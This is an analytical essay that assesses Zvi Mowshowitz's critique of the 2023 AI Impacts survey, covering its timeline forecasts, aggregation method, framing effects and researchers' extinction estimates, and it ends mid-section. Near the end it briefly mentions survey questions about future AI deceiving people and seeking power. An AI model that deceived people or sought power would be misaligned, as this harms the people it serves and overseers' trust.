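# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers

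## The 2023 survey and Mowshowitz's post about it

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring poll that asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues to forecast how fast AI will advance and how it will affect the world. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run it with outside collaborators since 2016. The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents and was probably the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time.

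In January 2024 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a long commentary on the results, *AI Impacts Survey: December 2023 Edition*. Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a blog mostly about AI, and cross-posts to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI risk. He went through the survey chart by chart and found that many of the answers were inconsistent with each other. He still firmly concluded that much of the field takes seriously the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, known as existential risk.

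Respondents filled in the questionnaire in October 2023, and AI Impacts announced the results on 4 January 2024, together with a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Mowshowitz quotes the preprint at length but does not explain the "December 2023" in his post's title, which is best read as a loose name for the 2023 edition. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the final version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Its headline forecasts match the preprint's, but it fixes some slips. For example, the preprint gave the number of tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years as four, then listed six.

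### Who took part

Grace and colleagues counted people as experts if they had published in 2022 at any of six venues: the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. After 1,607 messages bounced or failed, 18,459 working addresses remained. Of the people at those addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, and 95% of those respondents finished the survey.

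AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a small pilot that the team ran before the main survey. In it, 1,003 randomly chosen researchers were offered $50 to take part, and another 1,003 received the same invitation without the offer. Those offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the $50 to everyone, including the people it had first asked to answer for free. The main invitations went out on 15 October and the survey closed on 24 October. The team described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong views about AI risk would have less influence on who opened it. Critics have still questioned who chose to answer, and that dispute matters for how far readers can rely on the forecasts.

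Mowshowitz, like Grace and colleagues, compares the 2023 results with those of two earlier editions. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2022 survey had 738, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The 2023 survey widened the pool to six venues, which could have skewed the comparison, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample. Most of the questions stayed the same, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts has since released a newer edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with data from 2024.

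### Different people answered different questions

Comparing the survey's answers requires knowing who answered what, because the team sent most questions to a random subset of respondents. The full list was too long for one sitting (the team put the median time at 16 minutes). In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods, Grace says that this subset was usually between 5% and 50% of respondents. One group forecast when machines would outdo people at every task (1,714 answers entered the analysis), and a separate group forecast when machines would be able to take over every occupation (774 usable answers). Respondents who were asked about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, each saw four from a list of 39, which gave each milestone around 250 estimates. Each person saw one of three wordings of a question about human extinction. A few questions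 went to everybody, including one about the overall long-run impact of advanced AI.

This limits what we can conclude from an inconsistency. Suppose a lecturer asks half of a large audience to guess a tower's height in metres and the other half to guess it in storeys, and the two averages imply very different heights. Nobody has contradicted themselves, since each person guessed only once. But if the lecturer split the audience at random, the two halves should know roughly the same amount about towers, so a large mismatch has to come from how the lecturer asked.

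The same reasoning applies to ESPAI. When two random groups of researchers give answers that cannot both be right, the gap is good evidence that wording, order or context affects answers across the field, or that people thought the two questions were about different things. It does not show that any particular researcher holds two incompatible beliefs. Mowshowitz tends to write as if one body of people had given both answers, as when he asks whether "they actually expect" machines that surpass humans at everything to sit idle for generations. This is a fair complaint about the survey's combined output, but the survey's design does not support it as a description of what individual respondents think. The question on overall impact is an exception. Everyone received it, so anyone can use the public, anonymised responses to compare a respondent's answer with what the same person said about extinction.

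### Two definitions of human-level AI

The argument over dates depends mostly on two terms. Under the survey's definitions, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions therefore use the same standard of performance, but HLMI applies it to tasks and FAOL to occupations.

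Under both definitions, respondents were also to ignore any aspect of the work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". If someone could build a machine to do surgery better for less money, a hospital that kept its human surgeons out of habit, law or affection would not delay either date. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

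Mowshowitz calls HLMI a very high bar, and he is right about the wording, since "every task" includes plumbing and nursing as well as mathematics and programming. A system that could do all office work but could not wire a house would not qualify.

### From three numbers to a forecast

The survey's dates are calculated from the responses, so 2047 could appear in the results even if no respondent named it. The team randomly assigned each respondent one of two question formats, which stayed the same throughout. In both formats, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. In the fixed-probabilities format, they saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. In the fixed-years format, they saw three dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI) and gave a probability for each.

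For example, suppose an invented respondent, Ana, was assigned the fixed-probabilities format and gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Three points do not give a probability for every year, so the analysts fit a curve to them, using the cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero, climbs, and levels off towards 100%. Its shape parameter governs how the rise begins, and its scale parameter stretches the curve along the time axis. A shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fit Ana's answers well. The resulting curve gives 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50, slightly below her 90%. It also gives values she never stated, such as 24% after 10 years and 81% after 40.

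If Ana had been assigned the fixed-years format and held the same beliefs, she would have answered 24%, 50% and 81%, and the fitted curve would have been almost the same. But real respondents' answers differed between the formats. Grace and colleagues report that people with the fixed-years format put the 50% point for HLMI 34 years away, while people with the fixed-probabilities format put it 17 years away. This is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked. The team did not know which format was more accurate, so they combined the two with equal weight.

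The last step joins all the individual curves into one, which the survey's authors call the aggregate forecast. For any year *t*, they take the probability that each respondent's curve gives to the milestone by that year and compute the ordinary average:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here *F<sub>i</sub>* is respondent *i*'s curve, and *n* is the number of respondents. If Ana's curve is at 50% for 2043 and a more doubtful colleague's is at 10%, their combined forecast for 2043 is 30%. The headline year is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. It generally differs from both the mean and the median of the years in which individual respondents' curves reach 50%.

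The analysts entered "never" as 100 million years, so a respondent who gave that answer throughout adds almost nothing to the average probability for any year this century. If a fifth of respondents did so, the other four fifths would need to average 62.5% for the overall average to reach 50%. These respondents delay the headline date, but they cannot push it out indefinitely, as they would if the analysts averaged years instead of probabilities.

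AI Impacts' later reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that can pass through all three points exactly. This made only a small difference to the aggregate. The reanalysis's author preferred the median of the curves to their mean, but called the mean a reasonable option. Before fitting any curves, the original team removed sets of answers in which the probability of a milestone fell over time, which is impossible. When someone answered "2033" to a question asking for a number of years, the team converted it to 10.

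### The headline results and the post's argument

Grace and colleagues give the following figures for the three editions. The last row comes from the question on HLMI's overall impact. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
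| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | 1,714 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 1,714 |
| Year with a 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 | 774 |
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 774 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% | 2,704 |

Mowshowitz argues that these numbers should not be taken as a set because they contradict one another. His main example is the 69-year gap between the 2047 and 2116 dates, and he finds other contradictions in the answers about extinction, about what would follow HLMI, and about which harms deserve concern. He therefore judges the answers separately. He considers the 2047 date "high but in the reasonable range" and would treat it as what researchers actually think, reasoning that they are probably clearer about tasks than about the automation of every job. He would set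 aside the 2116 date, except to track how answers to the same wording change between editions. He thinks the exact figure for extinction depends on the phrasing, but that under every phrasing researchers assign it enough probability to justify large investments and sacrifices to reduce the danger, even though they do not expect disaster as the default and disagree strongly about the odds. He therefore calls existential risk "a highly mainstream concern within the field" and says that anyone in the media who presents it as a fringe view either has not done the homework or is lying.

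## Why all tasks by 2047 but all occupations by 2116

Mowshowitz argues that because jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job better and more cheaply. FAOL should therefore arrive with HLMI or very soon after it, but the aggregate forecasts put it 69 years later. Throughout those decades, machines would also be better than people at AI research, so they should be able to remove any remaining obstacles. He concludes that the contrast "makes no sense", so he keeps the 2047 date and uses 2116 only for comparisons between editions.

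Separate groups gave the two dates, so the conflict is between group averages. Chance is a poor explanation, because the team assigned the questions at random and found the same pattern in all three surveys. The forecast date for FAOL was 77 years later than the one for HLMI in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what explains it.

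The gap is also there before anyone fits a curve. Tom Adamczewski, who wrote AI Impacts' December 2024 reanalysis of the survey, tabulated the raw answers. These are the medians:

| Question | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
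| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The 2116 date is sensitive to small changes in opinion because the average FAOL curve is very flat. Adamczewski found that the probabilities respondents' curves gave to FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%, and averaging the two groups flattens the curve. In his rerun of the original method, the HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, while the FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% only in 2843. A rise of five percentage points in the average probability would bring HLMI's 50% date forward by roughly three years and FAOL's by roughly ten.

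This weakens even the limited use that Mowshowitz allows for 2116. The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format and found a statistically significant drop, but the confidence interval for its size ran from 13 to 62 years. Comparing editions of the survey can therefore show which way opinion moved, but is much less useful for estimating how far it moved.

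### Possible explanations

Mowshowitz suggests that the gap may arise because respondents expect society to bar machines from at least one job, or expect that someone, somewhere, will go on working. Since FAOL covers every occupation, a single exception would delay it. But the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" rules out this explanation, because a legal bar does not make automating a job any less feasible.

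Respondents may have ignored the instruction, a possibility Grace and colleagues raise in the preprint based on their experience testing the questions. But both groups received the same instruction, so this explanation also needs a reason why the FAOL group ignored it more. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of the labour market, while "task" makes them think of what a machine can do.

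Other answers from the FAOL group suggest that a single protected job is not the main cause of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, these respondents gave dates for four particular ones: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. The survey's chart of milestones puts both surgeon and AI researcher later than HLMI. So the FAOL group expected machines to take longer to master AI research alone than the HLMI group expected them to take to master every task. Few people would expect a law to reserve AI research for humans, so the delay seems to apply to ordinary jobs as well as to the last one to be automated.

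The team also asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automatable. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. If respondents had mainly been thinking of jobs that society would protect, judges or clergy would have been more natural choices. The list also counts against another suggestion in Grace and colleagues' preprint, that people associate physical work with occupations but not with tasks. If they did, plumbers and builders would probably be near the top.

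The authors point to two further differences between the questions. The first is that only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for a disaster that halted progress. In Adamczewski's rerun, HLMI stands at 80% in 2110 and FAOL at 50%. If the groups agreed about everything else, FAOL respondents must have put the probability of a lasting disruption at about 37%, because 63% of 80% is about 50%. Even this high probability does not explain the gap in earlier years. If the disruption came almost immediately, it would only reduce HLMI's 50% in 2047 to about 31%, but the FAOL curve does not reach 20% until 2051.

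The second difference is the order of the questions. Before answering, FAOL respondents had just considered several jobs one at a time and picked out an especially hard one, while HLMI respondents had not. The hardest case determines when machines will be able to do *everything*, so forecasters ought to think about it, and the FAOL questions prompted them to. If this explains the gap, the HLMI group may have answered too hastily, whereas Mowshowitz believes researchers were thinking more clearly about tasks.

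A hint of the same tension appears elsewhere in the survey. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, which is three years later than their forecast for HLMI. It is odd for a forecast about every task to come earlier than a forecast about one of the hardest, though this is not strictly a contradiction, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that none of them has solved.

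A reader of the post suggested instead that people may take "task", which the survey did not define, to mean something bounded and self-contained. A job would then also include things that are not tasks, such as deciding what is worth doing or keeping a project going for years as circumstances change. The forecasts about AI research fit this explanation quite well. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of carrying out a machine learning study and writing a publishable paper about it within 19 years, well before the date for automating the whole job of AI researcher. Someone who thinks a researcher does more than write papers could accept both dates.

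A narrow reading of "task" makes some gap reasonable, but I find it hard to explain 69 years this way. Mowshowitz's point about AI research is strongest here. Machines that outperformed people at every bounded task could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results in any effort to automate the rest. For the gap to last that long, the remaining parts of jobs would have to stay unautomated despite an enormous amount of cheap, capable labour.

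The survey doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because the HLMI and FAOL questions differed in several ways at once. The team could test the explanations separately by asking some respondents about the same series of jobs before the HLMI question, and by adding the assumption about science to the FAOL question for others. The gap has persisted since 2016, but that doesn't help identify its cause because the wording has barely changed.

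### The format of the question

The 2047 date also depends on how the question was asked, which Mowshowitz's post does not discuss. It combines answers from the two question formats. The fixed-probabilities answers alone would give 2040, and the fixed-years answers alone would give 2057. Anyone who rejects 2116 because a change of wording should not move a forecast so far has to explain why they accept 2047, given the 17-year gap between formats.

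The shift towards earlier dates is better supported. Even the later of these dates was 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast from 2022.

For FAOL the effect of the format is much larger. Imagine two respondents who each gave the median answers in the table above. The first, with the fixed-probabilities format, gave FAOL a 50% chance within 70 years, which means 2093. The second, with the fixed-years format, gave it 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. These answers do not say when the probability will reach 50%, so the fitted curve has to supply the date. A gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a scale of 93 years matches them closely:

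$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-t/93}\left(1 + \frac{t}{93}\right)$$

This gives 0.5% after 10 years, 2% after 20, 10% after 50 and 50% after about 156, in 2179. The two respondents are therefore 86 years apart on the same question, more than the gap between HLMI and FAOL that started the argument.

The example uses group medians, so it does not reproduce the survey's own calculation, but it shows how much the FAOL date can depend on the curve. The second respondent gave no estimate for any year after 2073, so the forecast for the following century comes entirely from the analysts' choice of distribution. The first respondent's answers have a different weakness, because the question supplied the 50% and 90% figures and so may have encouraged people to think of FAOL as something that will become likely within a foreseeable period.

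### Choosing a date or pooling them

Adamczewski agrees with Mowshowitz that HLMI and FAOL are close to being the same event, but draws a different conclusion. He argues that analysts should combine the answers to the two questions, just as the original team already combined the two formats. He pooled both sets of responses, resampled the smaller FAOL group so that each question had equal weight, and replaced the mean of the curves with the median. The result was a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

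His main reason for pooling is that people tend to remember and repeat one headline number, so publishing two lets them pick the one that suits what they already believe. He looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint, from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL; six of those gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that many writers were already doing what Mowshowitz recommends, without telling readers that another wording had produced a date 69 years later.

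Pooling the two questions makes sense if both are imperfect measures of one belief. But if many FAOL respondents were forecasting adoption, the pooled curve mixes forecasts of two different events, and 2073 is not a good estimate of either. Adamczewski says he has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement. He has very low confidence in the switch from mean to median, which has a large effect on the numbers and tends to make the combined forecast look more certain. The fairly narrow range from 2048 to 2103 depends on both choices.

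A separate set of questions provides the survey's best support for preferring the HLMI date. The team asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone had worked on speech recognition for five years and thought it had covered a quarter of the distance, their answers would imply a total of 20 years at a constant pace. Grace and colleagues report a median projection of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years that people gave for HLMI when asked directly and far from the 93 years for FAOL.

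Researchers probably know more about progress in their own area than about the future of all labour, so this projection deserves some weight. It may even be too long, because it does not account for acceleration, and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. The paper's formula also gives the whole span from the respondent's starting point, so the remaining time would be shorter still if the team did not subtract the years already worked. But half of the projections were longer than the median of 19 years. HLMI and FAOL also both require machines to master the slowest areas, and respondents' areas do not cover everything people do for a living.

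I think Mowshowitz is right that 2116 is a poor summary of what researchers believe, but he gives too little reason to trust 2047 instead. The 2047 date comes from the question wording that produces earlier dates, and it is an average over two question formats that gave different answers. Anyone who quotes it should at least mention the FAOL date of 2116 too.

### The years after HLMI

Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about what respondents expected to happen once HLMI exists. The team put one of three questions to each person in this part of the survey. AI Impacts gives the wording and the results:

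- 282 people gave the probability that there would be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The median was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty.
- 298 people gave the probability that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. The median was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.
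- 299 people judged an argument for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems that do nearly all research improve AI itself, and so make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

Mowshowitz suspected that the chart for the last question had its labels reversed. He was right that there was an error, as the chart pairs "quite likely" with 0–20% and "quite unlikely" with 81–100%. The version that Grace and colleagues published in 2025 has the same error. With the labels corrected, 29% of respondents considered the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, and 47% considered it unlikely or quite unlikely.

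He objects most strongly to the 10% figure. In his view, AI would be vastly better than humans "zero (0) years after HLMI", because a machine that works so differently from a brain would not surpass people at everything by only a small margin. One can add that HLMI arrives when machines overtake people at the *last* task, and by then they will have been ahead at most others for some time. Computers, for example, kept improving at arithmetic after they overtook human clerks. The question also counts a machine as vastly better if it is only vastly cheaper, and software is cheap to copy.

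The best reply is that machines can be better than humans at everything without being vastly better at everything. The question covers all professions, including those where machines have only just caught up. Suppose plumbing is the last job to be automated, and the first robot to beat a human plumber does slightly better work for slightly less money. HLMI would then have arrived, but machines would not yet be vastly better at all professions. They might be soon afterwards, but the robot needs motors, materials and energy, and its price may not fall sharply within two years. So "zero years" is too strong on a literal reading, although 10% within two years still seems low if machines are also researching how to build better robots.

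Delays matter more for the question about technological progress, because it concerns what happens in the world, while HLMI requires only that the machines be feasible. People would still have to build enough of them, give them laboratories and factories, wait for experiments to finish, and get approval for new drugs or power plants. Mowshowitz considers a tenfold acceleration obvious unless people have the wisdom and ability to mostly refrain from using the technology. But progress could start slowly without that much restraint, and a 20% chance of such an acceleration within two years is easier to defend than he allows.

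The thirty-year answers are harder to defend. A median of 60% leaves a 40% chance that no machine is vastly better or vastly cheaper than people across all professions, three decades after machines became better and cheaper at every task, including AI research. Slow construction and cautious regulators can explain a few years of delay, but they don't explain thirty well. Respondents may have doubted that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, or pictured HLMI as less capable than its definition says. The only median to change since 2016 was the thirty-year figure for vastly better machines. It rose from 50% to 60% by 2022 and stayed there after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, even as the expected date of HLMI came 13 years closer.

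## The answers about extinction, other harms and what to do about them

People who follow AI often compare their "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability they give to an existential disaster caused by AI. The ESPAI team asked for something like it in four ways. Every respondent estimated the chance that HLMI would turn out "extremely bad" in the long run, and each also answered one of three questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

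| What respondents estimated | Answers | Mean | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |

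The last three questions covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures where people survive but permanently lose power over their own affairs. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace says it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that some wrote in other kinds of disaster. A headline about a "16% chance of extinction" would therefore overstate their answers.

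### Losing control of AI

Mowshowitz calls these numbers "a direct contradiction". The clearest conflict is between the 16.2% for AI advances in general and the 19.4% for inability to control AI. If people lose control of an AI system and it wipes them out, AI advances have caused their extinction. The general question also covers other ways AI could lead to disaster, such as a terrorist group using an obedient AI to design a virus, so the answer to it should be at least as high as the answer about control.

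The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating a specific event as more probable than a broader event that includes it. In the best-known example, psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active young woman called Linda, and most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Mowshowitz alludes to this experiment and asks whether the survey's respondents made the same mistake.

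People given the Linda problem compared the two descriptions side by side, but each survey respondent saw at most one of the extinction questions. The same pattern had appeared a year earlier, with medians of 5% for the general question and 10% for the control question. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) pointed out that different people had answered each question, so the two results did not have to be logically consistent. It suggested that the cause was either noise or the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture.

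The larger 2023 sample makes noise a much weaker explanation. The answers had a standard deviation of 26 points for the control question and 23 for the general one, which gives the difference between the means a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{26^2}{661}+\frac{23^2}{1321}}\approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

The difference of 3.2 points is about 2.7 standard errors. If the two groups' true averages were equal, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. In 2022 the means were 20.5% and 15.7%, a larger gap but only about 1.8 standard errors, because just 162 and 149 people had answered. The 2022 result would be unconvincing alone, but the difference is in the same direction.

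Mowshowitz also suggests that mentioning loss of control may have biased people, or may have made them consider a danger they had been overlooking. Support theory, which Tversky developed with Derek Koehler, is compatible with both explanations. *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method and to Suggest Corrections* (2013) describes a typical finding that people's probabilities for the separate parts of an event add up to more than their probability for the whole, and that the excess grows as the parts become finer. According to support theory, people asked about "AI advances" have to think of the dangers themselves, and they miss some.

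Naming an example does not always raise the estimate, though. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) discusses an experiment in which people gave death from disease a lower probability when the question singled out pneumonia, an unlikely cause, and grouped the other diseases together. If the same holds for AI, the high answers about control suggest that researchers found disaster through loss of control fairly easy to imagine. The answers don't show which number to trust, since 16.2% is too low if people answering the general question overlooked a real danger, and 19.4% is too high if the control question led them to overestimate a vivid scenario.

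The conflict also affects an argument Grace makes in the AI Impacts FAQ. She reasons that if the median researcher gives a 5% chance of disaster within 100 years, the same group's median for a disaster at any time must be at least 5%. This is sound, but the same reasoning applied to the control question gives a minimum of 10%, and people who answered the general question directly had a median of 5%. Her conclusion that the median is at least 5% still holds, since the answers to every wording support it.

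The 100-year question doesn't have this problem. Its mean is 1.8 percentage points lower than the general question's, and a lower mean is expected for a narrower event. The gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Taken at face value, the gap would mean that respondents put about a ninth of the risk more than a century away.

### The 9% answer

The 9% mean for an "extremely bad" outcome is also puzzling, because it should be higher than 16.2%, if anything. "Extremely bad" is a broader category than extinction or disempowerment, and respondents to this question had to assume that HLMI would exist, while those answering the general question could allow for it never being built. One reader of the post suggested that some people might think disempowerment would be good, perhaps because machines would govern better. A few respondents may think so, but the question described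 the disempowerment as comparable to extinction, so that view probably explains little of the gap.

The format of the question is a more promising explanation. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, whereas they gave a single number for the extinction questions. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* describes a partitioning effect that fits this difference. People give an event a higher probability when they weigh it against one catch-all alternative than when that alternative is split into several. One account of the effect is that people start from an "ignorance prior", an equal share for every option, and do not move far enough from it. The starting point is 20% with five outcomes and 50% with a yes or no.

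A small pull towards those starting points would be enough to produce both means. If a respondent's real belief is 5.5%, and the answer is an average that gives 76% of the weight to that belief and 24% to the starting point, the answer would be 9% on the five-way question and 16.2% on the yes-or-no question.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) suggests a related cause, which is that random noise in people's judgment makes unlikely events seem likelier than they are, so separate estimates tend to add up to too much. Someone who estimated each of the five outcomes alone might well reach more than 100%. The survey did not allow this, so such a respondent would have had to lower at least one estimate.

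But the 2022 results suggest that the format doesn't fully explain the gap. That year's respondents saw the same five outcomes and gave "extremely bad" a mean of 14%, close to the 15.7% for extinction. By 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" had dropped to 9%, while the extinction figure had barely moved. The 15.7% came from only 149 people and has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a moderate gap could have gone unnoticed in 2022. Even so, the five categories stayed the same, so something else seems to have changed. For 2023 the team changed the order of the questions and put the extinction questions at the end, long after the one about overall impact. Respondents may have become more worried as they went along.

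Mowshowitz also considers one answer to the five-way question senseless. According to AI Impacts, respondents gave a "more or less neutral" outcome a mean probability of 21% and a median of 20%. He argues that machines better than people at everything might bring something wonderful or destroy everything worthwhile, but could not leave the world much as it was. The only neutral outcome he can imagine is that someone builds HLMI, uses it to stop anyone else from building one, and otherwise leaves things alone.

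Respondents could have used "neutral" to mean that HLMI would bring enormous changes whose benefits and harms roughly cancel out, since the question asked about its overall value for humanity. It would be surprising, however, if they cancelled out as often as one time in five. The median is also exactly 20%, the share that an ignorance prior would give to each of the five outcomes, so some of these answers may mean "don't know".

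Mowshowitz does not object to the uncertainty in the other answers, and calls a wide spread wise. In the published paper, Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, almost half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

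### How to report p(doom)

Mowshowitz points out that very little separates the survey's medians of 5% and 10%. People prefer round numbers, and almost nobody answers 7%. If 53 of 100 respondents say 5% and 47 say 10%, the median is 5%. If four people then switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only 0.2 points. Similarly, 47% of the survey's respondents gave at least 10% on the general question, where the median was 5%, and 51% did on the control question, where it was 10%. That difference is less than two standard errors, so the evidence that wording matters comes mostly from the means.

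Mowshowitz estimates that the "real" median is about 8%, without showing a calculation. He recommends reporting a median of 5% to 10% depending on the wording and a mean of 9% to 19%, and he considers "a one in ten chance of doom" a little loose but tolerable. His ranges are a fair summary, but the 9% comes from the five-way question, and the three direct questions about extinction gave means of 14% to 19%. A worried minority also raises the means considerably. On the general question, the standard deviation is larger than the mean.

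Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a median probability of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. This difference is hard to interpret, because the first group may have thought about it more because they were worried. A table in both versions of the paper shows a much larger gap, with 71% of those who had thought more giving an extremely bad outcome a probability over 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The table is probably wrong, because for it to agree with the overall figure of 38%, only about 2% of the respondents between these two groups could have given 10% or more.

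These answers support Mowshowitz's view that existential risk is a mainstream concern among AI researchers, and that most do not expect disaster. On the five-way question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. But the concern is not unanimous. When the team asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% chose "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

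Other surveys that Grace and colleagues cite also found substantial concern, at somewhat lower levels. In a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of people who publish on computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

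### Deepfakes at the top of the list

The team also showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The five that most people rated as a "substantial" or "extreme" concern were:

- the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes (86%)
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale (79%)
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%)
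- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- worsening economic inequality (71%)

Mowshowitz thinks these worries are "in all the wrong places". He argues that anyone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction should be extremely concerned about that. He suggests that respondents either named the concerns socially expected of them or pictured only present-day kinds of AI and forgot the HLMI they had forecast elsewhere.

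There are good reasons for some of the difference. The thirty years from October 2023 end in 2053, only six years after the combined forecast's 50% date for HLMI, so respondents could expect AI to fall short of HLMI for much of the period, whereas deepfakes already existed. "Concern" is also ambiguous, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, because a scenario may deserve it for being likely, for being potentially disastrous, or for both. If the word means "likely to be a problem", someone who is certain that deepfakes will do moderate harm and gives a catastrophe a 5% chance could reasonably call deepfakes more concerning.

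This reply does not work if concern means expected harm, since even a 5% chance of human extinction outweighs a great deal of misinformation. Deepfakes also ranked first on "extreme" ratings alone, while AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful ranked tenth of eleven, so the ranking does not depend on counting "substantial" and "extreme" answers together. But extinction was not on the list, so respondents never ranked it below deepfakes. The nearest scenario, a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, came seventh.

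The survey's design somewhat supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that respondents were thinking about ordinary AI. Respondents who rated the scenarios did so before any question mentioned extinction. Their top worry was also the most common one in a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 citizens, where 85% were concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes. Experts and the public may have had the same news stories in mind.

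Mowshowitz thought the biggest concern should probably be "other", because the list omits so much. Only 115 respondents added a scenario of their own, and 75% of them considered it a substantial or extreme concern. People who add a scenario are likely to take it seriously, so this percentage is not comparable with those for the listed scenarios.

He makes a related complaint about a question on what AI will be like in 2043. Respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading systems would have each of eleven traits, and he finds the answers inconsistent with one another, though he does not say which ones conflict. He is especially puzzled that anyone doubts that some AI will deceive people to reach a goal without anyone intending it. That doubt is hard to explain, since "at least some" systems is such a low standard. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median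 below an even chance, which may help explain why powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked so low among the concerns.

### Faster or slower progress

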